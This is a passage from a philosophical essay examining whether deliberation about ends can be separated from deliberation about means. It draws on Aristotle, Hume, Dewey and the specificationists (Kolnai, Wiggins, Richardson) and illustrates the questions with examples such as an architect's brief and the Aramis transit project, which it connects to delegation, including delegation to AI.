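# Can deliberation about ends be separated from deliberation about means? Dewey, specificationism and delegation to AI

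## What does it mean to separate ends from means?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* defines practical reason as the human capacity to settle, by reflection, the question of what to do. Few philosophers would dispute this definition, but they disagree about how far the capacity reaches. On one common picture, a person first has an end, a goal such as health or money, and reasoning then finds the means to it. The American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) rejected this picture, as did a later group of philosophers known as specificationists, among them Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson. They argued that most ends are too vague to act on until someone has worked out what would count as reaching them. This matters in practice because people delegate tasks to builders, officials and now AI systems by naming a goal and leaving the rest to them.

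### The architect and the couple

Suppose a couple hire an architect and ask her for "a comfortable house". The couple are the principal, and the architect is the delegate, who acts on their behalf. Her discretion is the range of choices she may make without asking them, and such a short brief leaves her a lot of it. She will choose the foundations, the boiler and the door handles, and the couple would not want to be consulted about each one.

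Suppose also that the couple want to live in comfort for its own sake. Comfort is then a final end for them. If they instead planned to sell the house at a profit, comfort would be a means to money, and we would have to ask whether they wanted the money for its own sake. Whether something is an end or a means therefore depends on its role in someone's plans, and one thing can be both at once.

Roof insulation is an instrumental means to the couple's end of a comfortable house, because it helps to cause comfort by keeping the heat in. Warmth is a constitutive means, because being warm is part of what it is for this house to be comfortable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the same contrast: flicking a switch causes a room to light up, whereas playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. The entry also counts preconditions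 as means, such as registering for a conference in order to attend it. Planning permission for the house would be a precondition too, and it can be grouped with the instrumental means here, since it is not part of the comfort.

The architect faces a different question with each relation. Whether a given thickness of insulation will keep the bedroom warm in January is a matter of physics, and she knows more about it than the couple do. She can't use physics to decide whether one large open room is more comfortable than four small ones, and the couple may never have thought about it.

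### Aristotle and Hume

The classical statement of this picture is in Book III, chapter 3 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. In W. D. Ross's translation, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor, Aristotle says, does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. Each assumes the end and asks how to reach it. If there are several ways, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks how to bring that about, and so on, until he arrives at something he can do himself. Aristotle compares this to analysing a geometrical construction, where the last step found in the analysis is the first carried out. The architect can reason this way from comfort to warmth, from warmth to insulation, and from insulation to calling the supplier, which is what she does first.

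On the standard reading of this chapter, deliberation does not include thinking about ends. The text supports that reading less well than Ross's sentence suggests. Later in the chapter, where Ross again has "means", a translation of Book III titled *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance* has "what conduces to the end". This broader phrase covers constitutive means as well as instrumental ones, and Wiggins based his rereading of Aristotle on it.

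Aristotle's doctor takes healing for granted in his capacity as a doctor, and his craft gets its end from outside. Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics* ranks the crafts by which ends they serve. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves military strategy, and politics is above them all and decides which of them a state should study. The bridle-maker need not ask what bridles are for, because someone higher in the ranking has already asked. The people higher up can still deliberate about the ends that the lower crafts take for granted. In Book VI, Aristotle describes the person of practical wisdom as one who deliberates well about what contributes to the good life in general.

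The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a stronger claim in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40): "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." By "passions" he means all desires and emotions, including calm ones. He argues that reason discovers truths, above all about causes and effects, but that learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both. He also argues that reason cannot show that a desire is mistaken, because a desire does not represent anything and so cannot misrepresent it.

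According to Hume, a passion can be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. For example, a man who longs for a fruit will stop longing for it once he is convinced that it tastes bad. If neither mistake is present, Hume thinks the passion is not contrary to reason, even if someone prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

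Philosophers now call the view they draw from these pages instrumentalism. Fehige (2001), who defends it in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the view that the choice of means can be more or less rational but ends themselves cannot. It is doubtful that Hume was an instrumentalist in this sense. Hume adds that even in his two cases the fault lies, strictly, in the false judgement and not in the passion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many scholars conclude he was a sceptic about practical reason altogether. The entry illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher John Broome. A man in a burning hotel wants to live and knows that the open window is the only way out, but he sits singing on the sill until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so Hume, on the sceptical reading, cannot call him irrational, although an instrumentalist can.

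Aristotle and Hume both separate ends from means, but in different ways. On the standard reading, Aristotle keeps ends out of deliberation but thinks they can be right or wrong, since good choice in his account needs right desire as well as true reasoning. Hume puts ends beyond the reach of reason altogether. Someone who wants to delegate decisions about means while keeping control of the end could start from either position.

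### The regress argument

Both men also offer an argument, and it supports the picture better than the slogans do. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, imagines asking a man why he takes exercise. He wants to keep his health. Why does he want health? Because sickness is painful. Why does he hate pain? To this he can give no answer. He might have taken a longer way round, from health to his work, from work to money and from money to pleasure, and he would have come to the same sort of stop. Aristotle had argued in Book I that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would run to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". In steps, the argument runs:

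1. A person justifies an action by naming an end that it serves.
2. If someone questions that end, the person justifies it by naming a further end that it serves.
3. This cannot go on for ever.
4. So every chain of justification stops at something the person wants for its own sake, a final end.
5. A final end serves nothing beyond itself, so nothing can justify it, and there is nothing left to reason about.

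Given the first two steps, the next two are hard to reject. (A chain could form a circle, but if a person wants each thing in the circle only for the sake of the next, the wanting is as empty as before.) The problem is the last step. Schmidtz (2008) makes a more careful claim in *Choosing Ends*, that the final end that stops the chain cannot be justified in the same way as the links leading up to it. This leaves open whether it can be justified in some other way. To rule that out, the instrumentalist has to assume that a practical justification can only consist in serving a further end, which anyone who doubts instrumentalism will also doubt. The critics still have to describe another form of justification without turning the final end into a means.

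The regress argument also concerns only the question of why an end is wanted. The couple will soon run out of reasons for wanting to be comfortable, but they will still have much to discuss about what comfort would be for the two of them, on that plot and with that budget. Aristotle noticed this about the highest end. He observes that nearly everyone agrees the chief good is happiness, but that people disagree about what happiness is. He grants that naming it sounds like a platitude and that a clearer account is still needed. So a chain of reasons can stop at an end that nobody yet knows how to recognise. Even if every step of the regress argument holds, it does not show that the stopping point is definite enough to act on.

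### Dividing the labour

If reasoning is only about means, the work divides easily between a principal and a delegate. The principal chooses the end, which is a matter of what the principal wants, and the delegate, who may know far more, chooses the means. Aristotle's account allows for this. He says that people call in others to help them deliberate on important questions when they distrust their own judgement, and he counts what our friends can do for us among the things in our power, because the action still starts from us.

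The arrangement has several attractions. It makes responsibility easy to trace, since the architect is responsible if the roof leaks and the couple are responsible if they find that they never cared for comfort. It also uses experts' skills without letting them decide what others should want. And the principal keeps control, since a change of end at the top should change everything below it. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, the American philosopher Elijah Millgram finds, and disapproves of, the same assumption in the way bureaucracies work, where figuring out what to do means figuring out how to attain a goal. Writers on AI safety have used the picture too. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a "genie", an AI system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. His orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence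 could go with almost any final goal, likewise treats skill in finding means as independent of the ends it serves.

Philosophers have had their own reasons for liking this picture. The rule that people should take the necessary means to their ends assumes nothing about which ends are good, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it has seemed to be the only norm of practical reason that fits easily with a scientific view of the world. That impression may be wrong, because the rule binds people whether or not they care to follow it, which makes it the kind of objective norm that the scientific view was supposed to do without. Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, offers a simpler explanation, which is that instrumentalism has dominated mainly because nobody seemed to have a clear alternative.

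Even if we accept the division of labour, the principal has to provide more than a single stated end. Philosophers often hold that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, so that the couple's reason to have a comfortable house becomes a reason to lay drains. Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show the limits of this transmission. Someone who ought to take a job in Alaska could fly there, but flying is a poor choice because the flight costs more than the job pays. In an example from Ryan Millsap, Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display. Baking a giant loaf would give him the loaf but use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake.

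A delegate who knows only some of the principal's purposes can make either mistake. The architect who spends the money for the children's bedrooms on the best heating system on the market has found an effective means to warmth. To avoid the mistake, she needs to know what else the couple care about and roughly how much. An instrumentalist can accept this, because the couple could in principle give her a complete, weighted list of their ends. But people may not have such a list before they see any drawings.

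### Three claims in one

The phrase "separating ends from means" covers three claims, and a critic may deny one while accepting another.

The claim about concepts is that being an end is different from being a means. This is the weakest of the three claims and the hardest to give up. Health can be both an end and a means, but the two roles are still distinct. Constitutive means are a harder case, because a warm room is part of the comfort it serves, but even a part differs from the whole. Dewey's thesis that every end also causes further results need not contradict this claim, though it may seem to.

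The claim about deliberation is that people can settle their ends completely before considering the means. Someone can accept the claim about concepts and still reject this one. A tailor can distinguish the cut of a coat from its cloth, yet be unable to decide on the cut until he knows how the cloth will behave. Most critics attack the claim about deliberation. Kolnai titled an essay "Deliberation Is of Ends", and Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, argues that people can deliberate even about ultimate ends. On the instrumentalist's Humean view, nobody ever deliberates about final ends, so deliberation about means is separate only because there is no deliberation about final ends to combine it with. A planner who believes in reasoning carefully about values first and methods afterwards holds a quite different view, though both would give the architect the same brief.

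The claim about authority is that one party can have the right to decide on the end while another decides on the means. The division of labour depends on this claim, which is independent of the claim about deliberation. Suppose the couple discover that they cannot bear an open kitchen only when they see the architect's sketches. They have learned something about their end by looking at means, so their deliberation about the end was not separate from deliberation about the means. They still have the right to decide on the end, and have lost only the convenience of stating it once and leaving the rest to the architect.

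Authority can also fail when the end is clear. Millgram points out that people in a society of specialists rely on one another for work they cannot assess. A couple may know exactly what they want but be unable to tell from the architect's plans whether they are getting it. They keep the right to decide on the end, but may have little say over what the architect builds.

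## Why did Dewey think ends change as the means are worked out?

The person in the regress argument already has her ends and only has to answer questions about them. Dewey asked where such ends come from. He thought people are active before they have any purpose, and form purposes later from what they notice about the results. On this account, a person works out an end in the middle of doing things, usually because something has gone wrong, and she should expect to have to correct that end.

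### From a blocked habit to a revised end

A hungry newborn cries without yet knowing that crying brings food. After some feeds it makes the connection and begins to cry in order to be fed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* uses this case to explain the origin of an end-in-view, Dewey's term for a foreseen result that guides what someone does now. People hold an end-in-view provisionally, and may revise it as they learn what it takes to reach it and what follows.

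In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey tells a similar story about shooting and throwing. People did both before they had anything to aim at. They liked some of the results, began to aim, and then made targets to help them shoot better. The target therefore exists for the sake of the shooting, and Dewey concludes that an end-in-view is itself a means of guiding present action. A sailor steers by the stars in the same way, without trying to reach them.

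Most adult behaviour runs on habit and needs very little thought. People have to think when a habit stops working. Put together from Dewey's various accounts, the sequence is roughly this:

1. Something blocks a habit. The usual means may be missing, or circumstances may have changed so that the habit now does harm, or people with different customs may have to get along.
2. The person feels that something is wrong, often before she can say what. Finding a good description of the problem is part of the work.
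3. She proposes an end-in-view. It begins as a wish, a picture of some better state of things.
4. She examines the means to it and the consequences of reaching it. Dewey thought of deliberation as a thought experiment, in which she tries out courses of action in imagination.
5. She keeps the end, changes it or drops it in the light of what she has found.
6. She acts, and the results test both the plan and the end. She learns whether the plan worked and also whether she is glad to have what it got her.

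People do not always go through these steps in order. A doctor whose treatment fails may return from the last step to the second and reconsider the diagnosis.

In *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey calls an aim as it first appears "a mere tentative sketch". He grants that the sketch is sometimes enough to direct the activity successfully. In complicated situations, though, acting on it usually brings out conditions that the person had overlooked, and she has to add to the aim or take something away. Since Dewey claims only that this usually happens in complicated situations, one person who fixed a simple end and then reached it would not refute him.

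The test in the last step raises a difficulty. On Dewey's view, a value judgement succeeds if it solves the problem that prompted it, and solves it better than the alternatives people have tried or imagined. He recognised no standard outside practice. But a person can also get rid of a problem by describing it differently. A student who fails his exams and decides he never wanted the degree has ended his frustration, but it would be odd to say he has discovered something about what is worth wanting. Dewey's safeguard is that the testing continues. The student has to live with the wider consequences of his new view and may find that he does not like them, though this helps only if he is willing to notice.

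### Prizing and appraising

Dewey distinguished prizing from appraising to explain how thinking can change what someone wants. Prizing is immediate liking, which he understood mainly as a tendency to move towards a thing, hold on to it or use it. Appraising is judging a thing in light of what it takes to get it and what would follow from having it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses ice cream to explain the difference between prizing and appraisal. A child who jumps up and down and shouts "goody!" at an ice cream cone is prizing it. If the child says "I like ice cream", that reports the prizing without judging it. Appraisal starts when someone has reason to ask whether to go on valuing the thing. Suppose a woman gets a stomach ache from ice cream because she can't digest lactose. She could give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. She considers whether the pills have side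 effects and whether the lactose-free kind tastes good, then chooses the lactose-free kind. She now wants something different from what she wanted before, and she knows her reasons for the change.

The appraisal has produced a new prizing. Dewey thought tastes generally develop this way. A novice and a connoisseur may like the same thing, but the connoisseur can say which features she likes and has enough experience to trust that nothing about it will spoil it for her later.

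He also thought that this made value judgements testable. In his view, a value judgement is a prediction that acting in a certain way will have consequences the person will value. The woman can test hers by eating the lactose-free ice cream. Unlike Hume's man with the fruit, she had no false belief about the taste, and she still likes ice cream. Her aim changed because she learned what eating it led to. A follower of Hume will answer that she also wanted to avoid stomach aches, and that this desire explains why her aim changed.

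Dewey thought people only sometimes need to appraise the things they enjoy. In *Educational Values*, a later chapter of the 1916 book, he imagines a man who enjoys talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating his meals, reading and earning money, each at its own time. While the man is enjoying one of these things, it has intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake, and he has no reason to ask whether it is better than the others. When he has to give one up to have another, he must compare them in relation to some further end, and from that point of view they count as means. This leaves open where the further end gets its value, a question Dewey's critics would press.

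### The walker and the ditch

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the whole sequence with a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. She has been walking out of habit, but now she stops, and at first she feels only that she is stuck.

Suppose a woman wants to cross a ditch. She thinks, "I need to jump across", and then, "I need to build a bridge". Each thought is a first description of both her problem and a solution, and she can use it to work out what to look for. To jump, she has to know how wide the ditch is and how far she can jump. To bridge it, she needs to find a log. Eventually she concludes that she needs to drag this log to the narrowest part of the ditch and walk across, which is a full description of both the problem and the solution.

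So far the lake has looked like a fixed end. But the only log long enough is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her badly. The lake now seems less attractive. Then she notices a hungry-looking bear on the far side of the ditch. Crossing would take her to the bear as well as the lake, so she decides to stay where she is.

The log and the bear count against the lake in different ways. The log is a drawback of the means, so it would matter even if the far bank were safe. The bear is among the consequences of getting across, whether by the log or by a good bridge. Dewey thought it irrational to settle on an end before considering both.

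The example is less helpful for showing how the meaning of an end can change. The walker works out how to reach the lake in more detail, comes to value it less and decides not to go, but what would count as getting there stays the same throughout.

### The suit for the interviews

One possible objection is that the walker simply added up values she already had, and she feared injury more than she liked the lake. Dewey replied to this kind of objection with the example of a man buying a suit.

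The man buying a suit usually cares more about durability and a low price than about style. If these priorities were fixed, he could inspect the suits in the shop, apply his usual weights and buy the one that scored highest. Dewey thought this would hardly require deliberation. In practice, the man can't tell how much a quality matters until he sees it combined with others in actual suits and thinks about what he will use the suit for.

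He will wear this suit to interviews for a much better-paid job. That gives him new reasons, which don't all favor the same suit. He may decide that he has to make an especially good impression, so style now matters more than price. He may expect to care more about style once he can afford it, and buy the expensive suit now so that he will still like it after he gets the job. Or he may expect his tastes to change with his income in ways he can't foresee. He would then need the suit only for the interviews, so durability would hardly matter.

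His old priorities do not determine which of these lines he should follow, because he formed them while buying suits for another purpose. The use he sees for this suit changes how much weight he gives each priority. Dewey added that the change can last. A man who has thought hard about style because it might get him a job may come to like it for itself and care less about a low price. Style also has effects he did not want, since some employers may think a good employee does not show off.

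An instrumentalist can easily explain the first line of thought, since the man wants the job and style helps him get it. The reply that Dewey's cases are ordinary cost–benefit reasoning has a good deal of force here. The second line of thought is harder to explain this way, because he is choosing partly for the sake of tastes he does not yet have, and his present priorities may not determine how much those tastes should count. But the example is invented, so although it shows that a person could sensibly revise his priorities in a shop, we would need studies of changing goals to know how often anyone does.

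### Burning down houses for roast pork

In *Theory of valuation*, Dewey (1939) retells a comic story by the English essayist Charles Lamb. A house burns down with some pigs inside. People searching the ruins touch the pigs, burn their fingers, put them in their mouths to cool them, and so discover the taste of roast pork. They like it, and whenever they want more, they shut pigs in a house and burn it down. Lamb adds that fuel and pigs become very expensive, the insurance offices close, and people build flimsier houses, until a wise man discovers that people can cook a pig without burning down a house.

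Dewey argues that the story is funny only if we compare the end with the means. The villagers wanted roast pork, and they got it. If the value of an end had nothing to do with the value of the means, what they did would not be absurd.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that a valuable end is enough to justify pursuing it. It is less effective against a more careful opponent, who can say that the pork was as good as the villagers thought but their method of cooking it was stupid. The wise man's discovery seems to fit this reply, since he keeps the same end and finds a less wasteful means.

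Dewey could answer that "the value of the end" is ambiguous. It may mean how much the villagers enjoy the pork when they have it, which the fire does not change. It may also mean whether roast pork is worth burning down a house for, which a sensible person needs to know before she lights the fire. The story supports Dewey on the second question, which is the one that matters for deciding what to do. It gives no reason to think that the villagers' idea of roast pork was incomplete, or that learning to cook it without burning down a house changed what they wanted.

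### Three claims about ends

Dewey's thesis of the ends–means continuum is that every end is also a cause of further results, and that people have to appraise ends and means together. He and his readers often add that an end is incomplete until someone knows the plan for reaching it. These three claims are separate, and some are much better supported than others.

The causal claim is that every end has further effects. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey points out that when a ship reaches port, the sailor's activity takes a new direction, and the port is the beginning of whatever the sailor does next. In *Aims in Education*, he writes that every achieved end becomes a means of carrying activity further. The causal claim is hard to deny, because achieving an end is an event, and events have effects.

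Not much follows from this causal claim, however. The couple's comfortable house may help them sleep well and may also make them lazy, but they can still want comfort for its own sake. The claim only gives them a reason to think about life after they have moved in.

The worth claim is that nobody can properly judge whether an end is worth pursuing without looking at what must be given up for it and what else it brings about. The examples of the walker, the suit buyer and the burning houses all support this claim, and so does Dewey's treatment of the old maxim that the end justifies the means. He agreed that only consequences could justify a means. But he objected to "the end" in the singular, because an action has many consequences and people who use the maxim pick out the one they like. A lie that saved a man's soul would still affect trust between people in the way lies usually do. Dewey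 says that ignoring these effects is like holding a finger so close to your eye that it covers a mountain, and concluding that the finger is bigger.

Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, applied this idea to the Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky, who had written that the end justifies the means if the means really lead to the liberation of mankind. Dewey accepted that principle but complained that Trotsky did not stick to it. Trotsky deduced from a supposed law of history that the means was class struggle, so he never examined what class struggle would in fact bring about. Dewey did not rule out class struggle, but he wanted someone to examine its consequences.

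The claim about worth has strong support. Someone who chooses an action gets all of its consequences, so judging only one of them is a poor guide to whether to act.

Dewey thought that a person does not fully know what her end is until she knows how she would reach it. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he says that a wish becomes an aim only when someone works it out in terms of the conditions available for realising it. People watched birds and dreamed of flying, but flight became a practical aim only after they had studied how a bird, which is heavier than air, stays up. Many people must also have wished for light without oil or lamps, but it remained a dream until Edison studied glow-worms, lightning and the sparks from cut wires, and looked for ways to reproduce what he found.

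These examples show that knowledge of means can turn an idle wish into something a person can try to do. They also suggest, though Dewey does not say so, that what people end up with may differ a good deal from what they first imagined. Someone who had envied the swallows might not have recognised a seat in an aeroplane as the answer to her wish. But the content claim does not seem to hold for every end, since the walker already knew what it was to reach a lake. It is much more plausible for ends like the couple's, because they did not know what a comfortable house would be for them.

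A careful planner could accept the causal and worth claims and still proceed in two steps. She would list exactly what she wanted, and then decide which items to pursue after finding out what each would require her to do or give up and what side effects it would have. The worth claim implies that she should find this out before she commits herself. Only the content claim implies that she could not have written the list properly at the start.

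### Aims imposed from outside

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey offered several explanations for why so many people have believed, mistakenly in his view, in fixed ends. Aristotle thought that natural things had built-in ends, as an acorn has the end of becoming an oak, and it seemed obvious that human beings had one too. Scientists gave up such ends in the seventeenth century, but moral philosophers kept them. Dewey also attributed the belief to a love of certainty, and to habits so rigid that people notice only the consequences they are used to. These explanations do not show that the belief is false, because the regress argument does not depend on Aristotle's view of nature, and a belief held out of a love of certainty may still be true.

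His other explanation is about power. He imagines people who for generations have been handed bows and arrows, shown targets they had no part in making, and pressed to keep shooting. Someone among them would soon propose that human beings are naturally at rest, and that targets exist to force them to move. Dewey thought conventional morality and schools had come to look like this.

In *Aims in Education*, Dewey describes school authorities taking aims from whatever is current in the community and passing them to teachers, who impose them on children. The teacher can then use her intelligence only to accept the aim, and she has little reason to look closely at a particular child, because the aim applies anyway. The children are confused by the conflict between the aims that come naturally to them and those they have to go along with. If the aim does not suit the conditions, Dewey predicts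 that people will blame the conditions and leave the aim unchanged, so nobody learns from the failure.

Dewey comes closest to discussing delegation in these works when he criticises ends imposed by an authority. A ready-made end, he says, leaves the person who carries it out "nothing but a mechanical choice of means". This is the same division of labour that makes the instrumentalist picture attractive. On Dewey's account, it wastes a large part of the delegate's intelligence, which the principal is supposed to benefit from, because the delegate is the one who sees the conditions and what she sees can't affect the aim.

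Dewey thought teachers should have general aims but treat them as suggestions about how to observe, look ahead and choose. The aims a teacher acts on are more specific, such as curing John of bullying or getting a particular boy to read Walter Scott instead of cheap detective stories. Dewey even thought it better for a teacher to have many general aims, because each draws attention to something another leaves out. They supplement one another like the views from several mountains, although nobody can climb all the mountains at once.

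Dewey conflates two complaints here, that the aim comes from somebody else and that it can't change in response to what the person doing the work finds out. He connects them by saying that an end set up outside an activity is always rigid, but this is an exaggeration. The couple's wish for a comfortable house comes to the architect from outside, yet she can tell them that the plot is too wet for a cellar, and they can then change the brief. An aim from outside is harmful in Dewey's sense if nothing the person doing the work discovers can reach the people who set it.

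Pupils also differ from delegates. Education is supposed to benefit the pupil, so it is a serious objection that the aim isn't really his own. An architect designs a house for somebody else to live in, and she would be a bad architect if she insisted that its aims grow out of her own experience. Dewey also limited teachers' freedom to choose aims. He thought it as absurd for a teacher to set up her "own" aims as the proper objects of the children's growth as for a farmer to ignore the soil. His view supports giving the person doing the work a part in revising the aim, but it does not settle who decides if she and the person she is working for disagree.

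### Is the relation between ends and means symmetrical?

The philosopher Lowell Nissen argued that both Dewey's attack on the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value and the continuum he proposed instead fail. Several of Nissen's objections target Dewey's claims that means and ends have equal standing. In *Aims in Education*, Dewey says that in a healthy activity the distinction between ends and means is "only one of convenience". In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he calls them two ways of regarding the same actuality.

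Nissen replied that the relation is not symmetrical, and the ditch example shows that he was right. If the walker loses interest in the lake, she has no reason to drag the log, but her interest in the lake does not depend on the log in the same way. If she loses the log, she may want to reach the lake as much as ever and look for another way across.

Dewey can give up symmetry without much loss. His essay on Trotsky describes two kinds of dependence. The result people get depends on the means they use, as an effect depends on its cause. Means depend on ends because people have to judge means by their results. The worth claim needs only that ends and means depend on each other, though in different ways. A high price can change someone's mind about an end even if the end matters to her in a way that the price does not.

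Nissen also objected that some means form no part of their end, as scaffolding is no part of the couple's comfort, and that people do not always prize the means as much as the end. Dewey seems to concede both points in his own example of a farmer. One farmer is fond of his plants and animals. Another sees them only as things he has to use to get something else, and his work becomes drudgery. Dewey thought the fond farmer had the better life, and perhaps he does. But then the unity of ends and means is something to hope for in work, and many people's work lacks it.

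The distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value also still applies. Dewey used it in 1916, when he wrote about the man who enjoys symphonies. Later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that whether a quality such as style is intrinsic or instrumental depends on how a person regards it at the time. This is reasonable, but it still distinguishes between two attitudes a person can take. A man who likes stylish suits and a man who only wants to impress an interviewer will behave differently when the interviews are over.

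It is less fair of Nissen to suggest that Dewey comes close to a utopian belief that means must resemble their ends. Someone with that belief would reject class struggle as a route to a peaceful society without having to look at the evidence. Dewey refused to do this and asked for an examination of what the struggle would lead to.

### Does some value have to be given?

A more general objection goes back to the regress argument. The walker gives up the lake because she is afraid of injury. If she did not mind being hurt, nothing about the log would count against crossing. Dewey therefore seems to have to take some value for granted. If so, either there is an ultimate end outside practice or he is a Humean with a more elaborate account of the means.

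Dewey accepted the premise, writing that judgement comes up at some point against "the brute act of holding something dear". A person who examined all her prizings at once would have nothing to guide her. But he added that she can later examine the prizings she relies on now, and that acting on them may lead her to do so. The walker relies on her fear of injury today. Next month she may ask whether she has become too timid, and she will then rely on other things she cares about.

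Dewey's essay on Trotsky follows the same pattern, although he does not remark on it. He takes the liberation of mankind as given and asks for a free and unprejudiced search for the means to it. The concession makes this consistent with his advice against fixing ends in advance, since an inquirer can hold an end fixed for the time being as long as it is open to question later.

This is a good reply to the demand for an ultimate end. Every deliberation takes something for granted, but it does not follow that all deliberations take the same thing for granted. The critic needs this second claim to show that some end cannot be reasoned about.

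It does not answer the objection completely. Every later examination will also rest on something unexamined, so a person never justifies all her values together. This would not have troubled Dewey, who thought that inquiry had no end. But a Humean can also accept that people examine their likings one at a time, and can say that each examination only sets some likings against others. *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive* describes a similar dilemma for readers who treat immediate liking and reflective judgement as differing only in degree. Dewey's theory becomes a kind of subjectivism if everything is ultimately immediate liking, and a form of idealism if everything is judgement, since there is then nothing outside thought to check it against. Dewey needs likings that reflection can change but that can also surprise the person reflecting, as when she buys the lactose-free ice cream and finds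 it horrible. Such likings seem possible, but they do not explain what makes one revision better than another when both leave the person content.

### The end and the plan for it

Nissen's most damaging charge is that Dewey confuses an end with the plan for achieving it. If a builder runs out of bricks and uses timber, the plan for the house has changed, but it would be strange to say on that ground alone that the couple have a new end. Dewey's use of some of his central terms leaves him open to this charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what he called a "desire" is closer to what other people call an intention, a purpose or even a plan. If the end includes the plan, nobody has the whole end until she has the whole plan, and the end changes whenever the plan does. The content claim would then be true by definition, and an instrumentalist could accept it without changing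 her view.

Part of the charge can be answered, because in 1938 Dewey separated the end, which is the outcome people actually reach, from the end-in-view, which is their idea of that outcome. A man's idea of the house he is going to build guides him while he builds, and it is different from both the house and a list of steps. So Dewey had the distinction he needed between an outcome, an idea of the outcome and a plan, even if he did not always keep to it.

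According to the content claim, working on the means can change a person's idea of the outcome as well as the route. This is no longer true by definition, and the ditch and roast pork examples don't support it, because the walker and the villagers know from the start what would count as success. The suit example comes closer, because the man starts out looking for a good suit and works out in the shop what a good suit would be for this purpose.

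The couple's discovery about the open kitchen is a clearer case than any of Dewey's, because it changed their idea of comfort itself. But they also think they are getting clearer about the end they started with, not replacing it. Dewey says a lot about how ends change but very little about what makes the later end a more definite version of the earlier one.

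## How does one reason from a vague end to a definite one?

In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson called the step from a vague end or norm to a more definite version of it "specification", and he set conditions that distinguish it from switching to a different end. Other philosophers had already described this step, and large engineering projects depend on it.

### Aramis

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, invested about half a billion francs in Aramis, an automated transit system. In a glowing description that Millgram (2008) quotes in *Specificationism*, the traveller would go to the station, sit down, punch in a destination and open a newspaper, and the seat would take him there without a change or a stop on the way. Anyone who spends hours in rush-hour traffic might want to build it at once, but Millgram asks, "build what?"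 The designers had not finished deciding what they wanted, so no supplier could bid on a part from that description.

Some of the decisions designers face in such a case are engineering decisions, such as how closely one car can safely follow another. Others are harder to classify, such as whether a cabin shared with three strangers would still be the system people had been promised, and whether it would matter if the car stopped once to let one of them off. An engineer can say what each version would cost, but she can't tell from the costs which version would count as Aramis.

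The RATP, the Paris transport authority, had launched the Aramis project in 1970. According to the Centre de sociologie de l'innovation, a research centre in Paris, it came to nothing after years of research. The French sociologist Bruno Latour investigated the failure in his book *Aramis, or, The love of technology*. Its prologue is titled "Who Killed Aramis?", and only the chapter on a decision made in 1984, fourteen years after the launch, has a title in which Aramis "Exists for Real".

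The vague description is not necessarily to blame for all this. Projects also fail for lack of money or political support, and a definite design can turn out to be a bad one. Millgram's argument depends only on the project's early stage, when people could already be enthusiastic about Aramis although nobody could yet have built it.

### Kolnai and Wiggins

The title of Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends", contradicts Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means. *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack, 2013) cites Kolnai for the view that people choose only ends. This sounds wrong, since people plainly think about means, such as which train to catch or which drug to take.

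The view is more plausible if we ask when such choices require deliberation. Suppose two drugs cure the same illness and differ only in how fast they work. The doctor looks up which is faster and prescribes it. Now suppose the faster drug causes drowsiness and the patient drives a lorry for a living. Pharmacology is no longer enough to settle the choice. The doctor and patient also have to consider how much a few weeks of his work matter compared with a quicker recovery, so their choice of means now involves deliberating about ends.

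A careful instrumentalist can answer this argument by saying that the patient had two ends all along, health and work, and is looking for the means that serves them best together. Nothing in the case requires either end to become more definite.

The British philosopher David Wiggins went further. *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins 1980, first published in 1975) starts from the Greek phrase that Ross translates as "means", which literally refers to whatever is "toward" an end. The phrase covers instrumental means, such as a cloak for someone who is cold, where the end is specific and settled and the question is what will bring it about. It also covers constitutive means, which Wiggins calls constituents of the end.

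If Aristotle meant both, his remark that we deliberate about what is toward the end does not rule out deliberating about the end itself. A person who wants to live well can deliberate about what living well would consist of for her, which is usually harder than working out how to bring about something she can already describe. Wiggins reads Aristotle as holding that finding and specifying the end is, among other things, an intellectual problem and belongs to practical wisdom.

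Wiggins supports this reading with Aristotle's remark that a person's choices show his character better than his actions do. If people chose only causal means, their choices would mainly show how clever they were, since a good man and a self-indulgent one may be equally skilled at getting what they want. Wiggins concludes that choice, for Aristotle, must extend to different specifications of the human end. The self-indulgent man's choices then reveal his character because they show his mistaken idea of a good life.

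### Did Aristotle mean what he said?

Many scholars, among them Terence Irwin, John Cooper and Martha Nussbaum, read Aristotle as Wiggins does. Cammack thinks they want to avoid the conclusion that Aristotle agreed with Hume, which would follow if he confined reason to means and left all ends to desire. They take him to say only that nobody deliberates about an end while working out how to reach it. A doctor treating a patient does not ask whether to heal, but he presumably asked himself earlier whether to become a doctor.

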